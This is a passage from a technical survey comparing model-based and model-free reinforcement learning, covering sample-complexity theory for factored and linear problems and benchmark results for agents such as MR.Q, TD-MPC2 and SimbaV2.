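A model-free method can use the factors too, if it can observe the state directly. In *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) developed a version of variance-reduced Q-learning for a learner that has a simulator and knows which variables influence which. They describe it as the first model-free algorithm with a near-optimal guarantee for factored MDPs.

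The method builds next states from parts of different samples. In the last transition of the earlier example, again with p = (−, +, +), the simulator returns (2, +, +) from (+, +, +) and (−, 2, 2) from (−, −, −). These two samples cover both possible values of every position. To update the Q-value of (−, +, −), the learner takes the first and third positions from the second sample and the second position from the first sample, which gives (−, +, 2). Two samples therefore provide next states for all eight states, and with m = 30 they would do so for about a billion.

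Sharing samples in this way works when the components depend on separate sets of variables. Otherwise, the learner has to divide the components into groups without overlaps and sample each group in turn. If C is the number of combinations of variables and actions for the largest component in each group, added up over the groups, the total number of samples is of order

C/((1−γ)³ε²)

ignoring logarithms and the cost of learning the rewards. For ten separate components of equal size, C is the tenth root of SA. If SA is 10 billion, C is only 10. Lu and colleagues prove the same order for a plug-in method that uses the same samples, so their bounds show no gap between the two families.

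This does not contradict Theorem 2. The algorithm is model-free under the informal definition because it never estimates transition probabilities, but it does not meet Theorem 2's definition because it splits states into their variables and recombines them, which a learner restricted to the small class's profiles cannot do. The two results also assume different access to data, since Theorem 2 concerns exploration without a simulator.

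The algorithm reduces only the number of samples needed. It still stores and updates a Q-value for every state and action, so its table for the 30-computer network would need at least a billion entries.

Real problems rarely factor exactly, and Lu and colleagues also analyse what happens if the learner ignores weak dependencies. This reduces the number of samples needed but biases the result. In one experiment with four state variables, they compared treating all four separately, forming two groups, and not factoring at all. Treating them separately gave the smallest error when samples were scarce, two groups did best with an intermediate number, and not factoring did best when samples were plentiful. In a simulated wind farm with a battery, ignoring the influence of wind power on electricity prices let the learner split the problem into three components. With 60,000 samples, this reduced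 costs by 19.3 per cent compared with an unfactored model-based method.

Their bound on the bias is too small as printed. It depends on the largest error in the probability of any single next state, but many small errors can add up. Suppose that one variable is 0 or 1 and never changes, a second takes one of 500 values at random at each step, and the reward equals the first variable. A factorisation that ignores the first variable's dependence on itself could predict that it always becomes 0. With γ = 0.9, a state in which the first variable is 1 then appears to be worth 1 instead of 10. But no single probability is wrong by more than 0.002, so the printed formula gives a bias of at most 0.18. Summing the errors over all next states, instead of taking the largest, would correct the bound.

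## Simple models with complex value functions, and the reverse

Sun and colleagues compared learners on factored problems, giving each one a function class guaranteed to contain the right answer. In a large state space, a learner usually has to search a class such as neural networks of a given size, which may not contain the right answer. Its success then depends on which of the dynamics, the optimal Q-function and the optimal policy is easiest to represent, and that ranking varies from problem to problem.

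### Shifting binary digits

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed a problem whose state is a number s between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles s and drops the integer part, which shifts every binary digit of s one place to the left. Action 1 does the same and then adds 2^−H, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon. For each action, the next state is a piecewise linear function of s with at most three pieces. The reward is 1 if the first binary digit of s is 1, minus a small penalty for using action 1.

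Suppose γ = 0.75, so H = 4, and s is 0.10110 in binary. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the first place four steps from now and earns a reward of 1, which is discounted to 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. The charge for action 1 is about 0.21, so action 1 is better. If the fifth digit of s had been 1, the addition would have turned it into 0 and carried into the place to its left, and action 0 would have been better. In general, the optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H+1 of s is 0.

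That digit changes very often as s goes from 0 to 1, so the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4 and about 2.5 × 10^30 for γ = 0.99. The optimal Q-function is a fractal. A piecewise linear policy needs a number of pieces exponential in H even to achieve 92 per cent of the best possible reward. Networks of *ReLU* units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, compute piecewise linear functions, so a network with a fixed number of layers would need exponentially many units.

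A learner with a model can search k steps ahead whenever it has to act, and use a stored Q-function only for what comes after, instead of storing the policy. Dong and colleagues proved that a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces is then enough for optimal behaviour. For H = 20 and k = 10, this reduces the number of pieces from about 2 million to 2,048. But a brute-force search has to try 2^k sequences of actions at every step, here 1,024, so part of the exponential growth moves from memory to computing time.

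The gap is therefore between methods that plan when they act and methods that store a policy or Q-function. A method that fits a perfect model and then uses it to train a policy network has the same difficulty as a model-free method.

To see whether such problems are common, Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with horizon 10 and at most four linear pieces in the dynamics. In 8.6 per cent of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. With a second generator, designed to make the dynamics fluctuate more, 68.7 per cent of the problems had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

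They then trained several methods on a problem with 765 pieces in its optimal policy and about 40,000 in its optimal Q-function. DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, fell short of the optimum even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. Two methods that trained networks on a fitted model also fell short. Searching just three steps ahead with a fitted model brought DQN's result close to optimal.

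Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to the limits of what the networks can represent. This can't fully explain DQN's failures, because a network with one layer of 16,384 hidden units can have up to 16,385 pieces, too few to reproduce the Q-function exactly but far more than the optimal policy requires. Difficulties in training probably contributed. They also report finding no realistic environment whose optimal Q-function a large enough network could not represent.

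### Circuits that cannot count

The number of linear pieces measures complexity only for piecewise linear functions. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead used the size of logical circuits, which applies to any function that a computer can store. They considered the class *AC⁰*, which contains the functions computable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in the number of input bits. The AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs. A theorem from 1984 shows that *parity*, whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, is not in AC⁰.

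Their simplest example has n bits as its state. Each action flips two chosen bits, and every step in the all-zero state earns a reward of 1. The dynamics are in AC⁰, because the next value of a bit depends only on its current value and on whether the action names it. The learner can reach 0000 from 0110 by flipping the two middle bits, but it cannot reach 0000 from 0100, because flipping two bits at a time keeps the number of ones odd. The optimal value is positive exactly when the number of ones is even, so a circuit for the optimal Q-function would also compute parity. Since parity is outside AC⁰, the optimal Q-function is too.

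Zhu and colleagues extend this to a broader family, the *majority MDPs*. A pointer moves along n bits, and at each step the learner either flips the bit at the pointer or moves the pointer on. Once the pointer has reached the end, every step on which the bits match a target pattern earns 1. With seven bits and a horizon of 15, the pointer needs seven moves. Correcting two wrong bits takes two more steps, which leaves six steps with a reward. In general, the value from the start is n + 1 minus the number of wrong bits. AC⁰ circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits are wrong, so they cannot compute this value either. The result also holds for nearly all problems in a variant where flips work only if the bits satisfy a randomly chosen logical condition.

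But a function that counts wrong bits is linear in the bits. With the pointer at the start, a single unit of a neural network can represent it exactly. Parity is also easy for circuits whose depth can grow slowly with n. For 30 bits, 29 two-input XOR gates are enough. The theorems therefore depend on the fact that AC⁰ circuits cannot count, and do not show that a value-based method with a neural network would have difficulty with these problems.

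Zhu and colleagues also measured how well small networks fit the dynamics, the reward and the Q-function. They trained agents on five systems in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as a walking robot and an inverted pendulum, then fitted networks to the next states, rewards and Q-values along each agent's trajectories. In all five, the relative error (mean squared error divided by the mean square of the target) was much larger for the Q-function than for the dynamics or the reward. Other ways of estimating the Q-values gave the same ranking.

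This supports their hypothesis, but the errors are hard to compare. A robot's state changes little in one step, so a network that copied the current state could score well. If each coordinate has a typical size of 1 and changes by 0.05 per step, the relative error of copying is 0.0025. A model's errors can also build up when a planner applies the model repeatedly, while a Q-function estimates long-term reward directly.

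### A machine beside a panel of lights

The dynamics can also be far more complex than the Q-function, because some coordinates of the state can follow rules of any complexity without affecting the reward. Dong and colleagues mention this in a footnote.

Suppose the machine from the first section stands beside a panel of 20 lights. The current pattern of lights determines the next one by some unknown rule, and the lights and the machine do not affect each other. Writing down the rule takes 20 × 2^20 bits, or about 21 million, because it assigns a next pattern to each of the 2^20 possible patterns. The optimal Q-function has just four values for each day, for running or repairing a good or a worn machine.

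The learner does not know the lights' rule or the probability that a run wears out a good machine, but it has 100 candidate values for this probability. Its model class contains every combination of a candidate value and a rule, or 100 × 2^(21 million) models. Solving them all would produce at most 100 different Q-functions. Sample bounds usually grow with the logarithm of the class size. This logarithm is about 14.5 million for the models and 4.6 for the Q-functions so, all else equal, the model-based bound is about three million times larger.

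A model-based method can need less data if it estimates the machine and the lights separately. It can then plan well even with a useless estimate of the lights, because errors in that estimate never affect the Q-values. A method that treats each combination of machine condition and light pattern as a separate state has to learn about the machine again for every pattern. Ordinary Q-learning has the same problem if its table has an entry for every combination and action, about 4.2 million entries in all.

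Planning in any of the candidate models gives a Q-function that ignores the lights. The value-based learner has an advantage because it receives only these Q-functions, so it does not have to discover that the lights are irrelevant. In the hidden-sequence problem of Sun and colleagues, every model had its own Q-function, so the class of models and the class of Q-functions were the same size, yet the model-based learner needed exponentially fewer trajectories. The sizes of the two classes are therefore not enough to determine which family of methods needs less data.

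### Models that predict only values

A model-based learner can also ignore the lights if it evaluates models only by their predictions of rewards and values. Grimm and co-authors (2020) called two models *value-equivalent* if they give the same results in the Bellman equation for a chosen set of policies and value functions. For value functions that ignore the lights, a model in which the lights never change is equivalent to the true one, and the huge model class reduces to 100 distinct cases. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns a model of roughly this kind.

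In principle, a model only has to give the correct rewards and the correct average of the optimal value function V* at the next state, for every state and action. V* then solves the model's own Bellman equation, so planning with the model gives an optimal policy, however wrong its other predictions are. But the learner does not know V* in advance, so it has to test models on a set of candidate value functions. The algorithm of Sun and colleagues can do this because it measures a model's misfit only through a chosen set of test functions. If none of these functions depends on the lights, models that differ only in their predictions about the lights have the same misfit.

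Using fewer test functions can also remove the benefit of a model. If the learner tests each model only by its Bellman error, it eliminates one candidate at a time in the hidden-sequence problem, as OLIVE does, and the exponential advantage disappears. Similarly, in LQR, LSTD is equivalent to learning a model that predicts only the features of the value function, and this takes more data than learning a model of the full linear dynamics.

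A value-equivalent model is also less reusable. If the factory owner starts paying a bonus when light 7 is on, a full model of the panel becomes useful, while a learner that ignored the lights has to start again.

### Where policies fit in

Sometimes the optimal policy is simpler than both the dynamics and the value function. Suppose the machine's wear ranges from 0 to 100 and the operator should repair it above a certain level. One number describes this policy, while the value function has 101 entries. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines separate complexity measures for the value function and the optimal decision rule. Under regularity conditions common in structured problems, the number of actions limits the rule's complexity, while the value function's complexity can keep growing with the state space.

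A particular policy can also be more complex than its value function. An expert operator might know two equally good ways to repair the machine and choose between them according to the pattern of lights. Predicting the expert's choices requires seeing all 20 lights, but the expert's Q-function does not depend on them.

This matters in *imitation learning*, where a learner copies an expert without seeing rewards. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, proved that a class containing the expert's Q-function is enough if the learner can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Without stronger assumptions, a learner with only recordings of the expert needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the class of expert policies. In their experiments, the interactive value-based method also outperformed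 methods that copied the expert's actions directly, especially when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

### When the Q-function is linear

Suppose that the optimal Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action, so that only the d weights are unknown. The learner could solve for the weights if it observed the optimal Q-values of d suitable actions, but it observes only rewards and next states. The optimal Q-value of an action also depends on acting optimally afterwards, which the learner has not yet learned to do.

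In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that this difficulty can be severe. Even with a simulator, any method that reliably finds a good action needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. They also gave an algorithm that comes within δ of the optimum using on the order of H⁵d^(H+1)/δ² samples, regardless of the number of states.

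Their construction uses the fact that a d-dimensional space can contain exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors. Each vector gives the features of one action, and the unknown weights equal one of these vectors. The corresponding action is the best, and all the others have values nearly identical to one another. At the last step, even the best action is better by only an exponentially small amount, so the rewards there give almost no information. The difference grows with each step back towards the start, where it is large enough to matter. The construction needs exponentially many actions, but *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (2021) gives a lower bound for problems with few actions.

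#### A clear best action

If the best action is always clearly better than the second best, learning with a simulator becomes easier and takes only a polynomial number of samples. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that the number can still be exponential without a simulator.

In their example, one secret action is better than any other by at least 1/24 in every state except the end state. Taking this action ends the episode with a reward of at least 1/8. Any other action leads to a state named after that action with probability at most 1/2, and otherwise ends the episode. Before the last step, the rewards and transitions for these other actions do not depend on which action is secret. The learner can therefore find the secret action only by trying it or by reaching the last step, where all the rewards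 provide information about it.

With a million actions and 21 steps, the chance of surviving to the last step is at most about one in a million. An episode tries at most two actions on average, so the learner typically needs hundreds of thousands of episodes. The construction uses about 4,000 features, so it has about 4,000 unknown weights. A learner with a simulator could query rewards at the last step directly and solve for the weights after about 4,000 well-chosen queries.

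#### What the bounds apply to

These lower bounds apply to every algorithm, including model-based ones. In the example with a million actions, there are only a million possible environments, one for each choice of the secret action. Even a learner with a complete list of them must search for the right one. The results therefore show that a linear optimal Q-function is a weak assumption, not that model-free methods are worse than model-based ones.

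Learning becomes feasible with further assumptions, many of them about the dynamics. Wang and colleagues list earlier results for deterministic transitions and for transitions that are linear in the features. They add two results for problems with a clear best action, and point out that the assumptions behind both implicitly restrict the dynamics. Guarantees for value-based methods therefore often depend on the dynamics, even when the methods don't estimate them.

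Another option is to assume that the Q-function of every policy, not just the best one, is linear in the features. A learner with a simulator then needs only polynomially many samples and computing steps. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, studied the cases in between, where the Q-functions are linear for a given set of policies and the learner has to compete with the best policy in that set. They proved that this is NP-hard when each policy in the set picks the action with the highest weighted sum of some known features. The theorem concerns computing time and leaves open whether a learner with unlimited computing power could succeed with a small number of samples.

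### A common measure for both families

The *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Foster and co-authors introduced in 2021, measures how hard it is to explore in a given class of problems. Suppose that the learner's current estimate is the model M̄, and that it will choose its next policy π at random from a distribution p. For a scale c > 0, the coefficient is

DEC(c) = min over p, max over M, of the average over π of [loss of π in M − c × D(M̄, M)]

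for the worst possible M̄. The loss is the difference in value between π and the best policy for M, and D measures how much the data collected by π would differ between the two models. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose p so that, whichever model is true, it either loses little or collects data that reveal the error in its estimate.

Up to constants, the resulting algorithm has regret of at most

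T × DEC(c) + c × log |M|

after T episodes, where |M| is the number of models in the class. The second term is the cost of estimating the model. It enters because D compares complete distributions of observations, including next states. Foster, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, point out that this can make the bound very loose in problems where value-based methods are known to succeed.

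The panel of lights is an extreme case. Suppose that DEC(c) = 1/c, a typical form for an easy exploration problem. The best c then gives a regret bound of 2√(T log |M|). With log |M| at 14.5 million and total rewards between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds the greatest possible regret until T reaches about 58 million episodes. The bound is this large almost entirely because it includes estimating the lights.

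Foster and colleagues avoid this by measuring D with Bellman errors, so the learner has to estimate only the Q-function. A straightforward version of this change makes the coefficient too large to be useful, so they bias the estimate towards Q-functions that predict a high value, a form of optimism. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) replaces the optimism with a term for the information the learner gains about which Q-function is correct. The resulting coefficient is at most the optimistic one plus a small additive term.

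Both papers call a method model-free if its regret bound does not depend on the number of models, even if the learner has the full list of models. Liu and colleagues group models with the same optimal Q-function and count the groups, so the panel of lights does not affect their bound.

Avoiding the need for enough data to estimate a model can mean a regret bound that grows faster with T. For problems where each policy's own data are enough to show that a Q-function is wrong, Liu and colleagues improve the bound from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3), compared with √T for the model-based bound above. At the T^(2/3) rate, reaching an average loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ episodes instead of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is a million episodes instead of 10,000, ignoring other factors.

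They do reach √T under *Bellman completeness*, which requires that applying the Bellman equation once to any Q-function in the class gives another function in the class. This is another restriction on the dynamics, and Viano and colleagues note that a learner cannot satisfy it simply by choosing a richer class. Realizability, by contrast, is always easier to satisfy with a richer class.

The known lower bounds for the DEC account for exploration but not for estimation, so it remains unknown how much of the log |M| term is unavoidable for a general class of problems. Liu and colleagues describe the exact trade-off between estimating a model and making good decisions as largely unsolved.

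## Experiments with neural-network agents

Practitioners train neural networks on problems that satisfy few of the theorems' assumptions. Their rule of thumb is that model-based methods need less data at first, but model-free methods eventually perform better because the model is biased.

The earlier LQR example with ten state variables shows how both halves of the rule could hold. After N trajectories, the excess cost was about 65/N for the fitted model and 29,000/N for REINFORCE with the value-function baseline. Suppose the real system is slightly nonlinear, so that the controller from the fitted linear model costs 1 more than the best linear controller even with unlimited data. If nothing else changes, the excess costs are about 1.07 for the fitted model and 29 for REINFORCE after 1,000 trajectories, and about 1 and 0.29 after 100,000. REINFORCE overtakes the fitted model at about 29,000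 trajectories.

### Why neural-network models are harder to use

Small errors can also build up when a planner applies a model repeatedly. Suppose that each prediction is off by 0.01, and that the system multiplies any existing deviation by 1.1 at every step. After k steps the predicted state is off by

0.01 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1^(k−1))

The error is 0.033 after three steps and 11.6 after 50. If the system instead multiplied deviations by 0.9, the error would never exceed 0.1. A good linear controller makes deviations shrink in this way, but they grow when a running robot is about to fall.

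The theorems for LQR also assume that the true dynamics are linear, so the model class contains them. A neural network may only be able to approximate the dynamics of a robot whose feet hit the ground. In LQR, noise pushes the state in every direction, so the data determine the dynamics everywhere. But a robot that has only learned to crawl collects no data about running, so its model has to extrapolate.

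Planning is exact in LQR because the Riccati equation gives the best controller for the fitted model. With a neural network, the planner has to search, and the search can fail even if the model is perfect. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions moves the agent forward and the other nine end its chances of a reward. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences of three actions has a 63 per cent chance of finding the right one. If the sequences are ten actions long, 1,000 tries give a chance of one in ten million. Acting directly on the correct value function would solve the problem at once.

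Most model-based agents combine a model with a value function. In the early 1990s, Sutton's Dyna system trained a model-free learner on experience simulated by a model. Later systems, such as PILCO in 2011, tracked the model's uncertainty to limit the effect of its errors. DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, trains a policy on trajectories generated by its model. Before each action, TD-MPC2 uses its model to search only three steps ahead, and it estimates the return beyond that with a learned Q-function. Each search runs for six rounds, with 512 candidate action sequences per round.

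### Comparisons at equal numbers of interactions

In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues compared these two agents with MR.Q, which they call model-free although it learns to predict the next state. They ran MR.Q ten times on each of 118 tasks, using the same tuning parameters throughout. In the table, each action the agent chooses counts as one interaction, even though the Control Suite repeats each action twice and the Atari games repeat it four times. The last column gives the best model-free agent other than MR.Q.

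| Benchmark | Interactions | MR.Q | TD-MPC2 | DreamerV3 | Other model-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 5 simulated robots | 1 million | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 1.57 (TD7) |
| Control Suite, 28 tasks | 500,000 | 835 | 783 | 530 | 566 (TD7) |
| Control Suite from images | 500,000 | 602 | 492 | 463 | 510 (DrQ-v2) |
| Atari, 57 games | 2.5 million | 2.54 | not run | 3.74 | 1.08 (Rainbow) |

In Gym, a score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches TD3, a model-free agent from 2018. In the Control Suite, the maximum score is 1,000, and in Atari, a score of 1 matches human performance.

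Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. On a Control Suite task in which a simulated dog has to run, MR.Q scored 569, TD-MPC2 scored 265 and DreamerV3 scored 4. On a task with a one-legged hopper, TD-MPC2 scored 425 and MR.Q scored 251. DreamerV3's clear lead in Atari came from a network with 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q's.

SimbaV2 does about as well as MR.Q without predicting the next state, so MR.Q's success does not depend entirely on that prediction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built SimbaV2 from SAC, a standard model-free agent from 2018, mainly by changing its network. SimbaV2 rescales the network's weights and internal signals to a constant length, which keeps training stable, and predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single Q-value. On 57 robot-control tasks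 with a million interactions each, SimbaV2 averaged 0.892, compared with 0.749 for TD-MPC2, 0.554 for SAC and 0.397 for DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues copied some of the other agents' scores from earlier papers.

Comparing TD-MPC2 with SAC supports the first half of the practitioners' rule, but comparing it with SimbaV2 contradicts that half, because a better network was enough to reverse the ranking. None of these comparisons tests the second half, because they all stop at a fixed budget and do not show where each agent's performance would level off.

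### Computation and implementation

Agents with equal data can use very different amounts of computation. Chang and colleagues timed agents on the same hardware for a million steps of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. MR.Q took 10 hours, while the model-based TD-MPC2 took 45, mostly because TD-MPC2 searches before every action. A model-based agent can therefore be less practical even if it needs somewhat less data, unless collecting the data is slow or risky.

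The choice of implementation can matter more than the choice between model-based and model-free methods. Fujimoto and colleagues reported a Gym score of 1.04 for TD-MPC2, while Chang and colleagues reported 0.41. The first group used a version written for episodes that end early, as when a robot falls over. The second used a later version meant to handle episodes whether or not they end early. On the simulated humanoid, the raw score was 6,071 with one version and 297 with the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that small implementation choices can determine whether an algorithm converges.

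Equal tuning is also hard to define. Fujimoto and colleagues used the default settings that each agent's developers recommend, and for DreamerV3 in Gym they used those recommended for the Control Suite. This avoids favouring one agent through extra tuning, but settings that suit one benchmark may not suit another. In their tests, a simpler loss for predicting rewards slightly raised MR.Q's average in Gym but lowered its Atari score by 0.79.

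### Replayed data as a model

SimbaV2 has no network that predicts the next state, but like MR.Q, it trains repeatedly on a replay buffer, which Vernade and colleagues describe as an implicit model. In a finite problem, we can make this link between buffer and model exact.

Suppose that Q-learning repeatedly draws transitions at random from the factory operator's record, in which a good machine became worn in 11 of 50 runs. Then 22 per cent of its draws for running a good machine lead to a worn one. Its values therefore converge to exactly the plug-in answer if the step sizes shrink suitably and the record covers every state and action. The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in the sample complexity of Q-learning applies to a version that discards each sample after one use.

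With continuous states, the buffer is a more limited model. Every next state in it occurred, so replaying single transitions cannot compound prediction errors. But the buffer does not record what would have happened after a different action. The Q-network has to estimate that action's value by generalising from similar states, whereas an explicit model can predict the outcome directly, though the prediction may be wrong.

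The number of training updates per interaction measures how much computation an agent spends on its stored data. When Lee and colleagues raised this number from 1 to 2 and then 8, SimbaV2's average score rose from 0.848 to 0.892 and 0.911, with no additional data. Earlier networks gained less because they overfitted to old data. On the hardest Control Suite tasks, SimbaV2's predecessor stopped improving at two updates per interaction unless Lee and colleagues periodically reset its weights. Comparisons of data efficiency therefore partly measure how well a network tolerates repeated training.

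### Predicting the next state without planning

MR.Q turns each state into a list of 512 numbers, called an *embedding*, and combines it with the action into a second list. It uses this second list to predict the next state's embedding, the reward and whether the episode ends. During training, it repeats the prediction for five steps along a recorded trajectory. The policy and the Q-function are separate networks that take the embeddings as inputs. MR.Q never uses its predictions to choose an action or to generate further data.

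Fujimoto and colleagues motivate their approach with linear value functions. They start from the equivalence between LSTD and a plug-in method, and bound the error in the resulting value function by the model's errors in predicting rewards and next features. Features that make these predictions easy should therefore also make values easy to learn.

MR.Q departs from this theory by predicting the next state's embedding without the next action and by using a nonlinear Q-function. When Fujimoto and colleagues reversed these and related changes to match the theory, the Gym score fell by 1.47, leaving the agent no better than one that acts at random. The theorem therefore explains the origin of the idea but not why MR.Q works.

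To measure the effect of the prediction task, they removed it and trained the embeddings only through the Q-function. The average score fell by 0.56 in Gym, from 1.46 to about 0.90, and by 0.19 in the Control Suite, on a scale where the maximum is 1. The loss was concentrated in the hardest tasks:

| Control Suite task | With prediction | Without prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 978 | 976 |
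| Humanoid, walking | 662 | 84 |
| Dog, trotting | 877 | 65 |

This test also removed the prediction of rewards and episode endings, so it does not isolate the effect of predicting the next state. An older method, OFENet, provides some further evidence. *NASDAQ* (2026) describes it as learning features for model-free agents by predicting the next observation. In the scores that Lee and colleagues collected, adding OFENet to TD3 raised TD3's Gym score from 1.00 to 1.32.

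These results fit Recht's point that in LQR each transition supplies more equations for a model than for a value function. MR.Q's prediction task supplies 512 targets per step, although they are partly redundant because they all describe the same next state. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the task "dense auxiliary supervision". Next states may also be easier for a network to fit than Q-values, as they were in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

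Researchers disagree about whether such an agent is model-based. Fujimoto and colleagues call MR.Q model-free because it does not plan, while Lee and colleagues list it as model-based. Under the informal definitions used for linear systems it is neither, since it estimates the dynamics but does not compute a policy or value from the estimate. It also does not meet Sun and colleagues' definition of a model-free algorithm, because it trains on more than the values of candidate Q-functions and policies. In their hidden-sequence problem, a learner trained to predict the final state would receive information about every position, which the Q-values leave out.

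The choice of prediction task also matters for model-based agents that train on imagined trajectories. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its observations, such as the pixels of an image. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, removed the reconstruction and trained a similar agent to predict the next embedding. This agent matched or exceeded DreamerV3 on the Control Suite and did substantially better on a set of tasks that require memory and spatial reasoning.

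### Adding planning to MR.Q

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of planning by removing the search procedure from TD-MPC2 and adding it to MR.Q, which already has a model to plan with. Across 12 Control Suite tasks, search improved TD-MPC2's performance on 11 and worsened MR.Q's on all 12.

Model accuracy does not explain this difference. On a humanoid standing task, the two agents' errors in predicting the next embedding were similar, and MR.Q's error in predicting the total reward of a planned sequence was 4.0, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2. Even so, searching lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

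Chang and colleagues attribute the harm to overestimated values. The search selects the sequence with the highest predicted value, which favours sequences whose values are too high, much as the maximum does in Q-learning. Normally the agent would try an overvalued action, get a worse result than predicted and correct the estimate. But the training target for the Q-function uses the action that the policy network would choose next, while the agent collects its data with the search, so the data may never include the actions whose values are wrong. Using the search in the training targets too would remove the mismatch but require 256 searches per update.

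MRS.Q offsets the search's bias toward estimates that are too high by training ten Q-functions and always using the lowest of their estimates. If the ten errors were independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest estimate would be too low by 1.54 on average, compared with 0.56 for the lower of the two that MR.Q uses. With only two Q-functions, MRS.Q's Gym score was 0.63 lower.

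The table shows the results after a million environment steps, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns are for HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, which has no hands in the first of these columns and has hands in the second. Except in Gym, the scores are total rewards divided by 1,000.

| Agent | Searches when acting | Gym | Control Suite | Without hands | With hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
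| MR.Q | no | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| TD-MPC2 | yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| SimbaV2 | no | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

In Gym and the Control Suite, prediction helps MR.Q a lot and planning adds little. MRS.Q scores higher than MR.Q in Gym, but the difference is within the statistical uncertainty, and MRS.Q does slightly worse in the Control Suite. Planning appears to be more useful for the humanoid with hands, where MRS.Q scores almost twice as much as MR.Q. Some of this gain may not be due to planning, because MRS.Q also has more Q-functions, a different kind of embedding and no added exploration noise. On HumanoidBench it also chooses a new action at every step, whereas MR.Q chooses one every two steps.

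Chang and colleagues show that an accurate model is not enough, and they present their results as a challenge to the view that compounding error is the main obstacle for model-based agents. But their agents search only three steps ahead, so errors have little time to compound, and the experiments do not show that longer plans would be safe from them.

### Scores and sample complexity

The theorems describe how the required data grow with a quantity such as the state dimension or the horizon. Testing them would require tasks that differ only in that quantity, and a count of the interactions each agent needs to come within a fixed distance of the optimum. The benchmarks instead measure an agent's score after a fixed number of interactions, and a score twice as high does not mean that an agent needs half as much data. The best possible score is also unknown for most of the simulated robots.

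HumanoidBench comes closest to such a series, because the same 14 tasks exist with and without hands, and the hands add dimensions to both the state and the action. If model-based agents generally handled higher dimensions better, as the plug-in method does in LQR, adding hands should lower their scores less. MRS.Q's score falls only from 0.59 to 0.58, but TD-MPC2's falls from 0.58 to 0.22, the largest drop in the table. The two agents that don't search, MR.Q and SimbaV2, lose 0.17 and 0.20. The effect of the added dimensions therefore depends heavily on other parts of the agent, since MRS.Q and TD-MPC2 both plan with a learned model and use the same search procedure.
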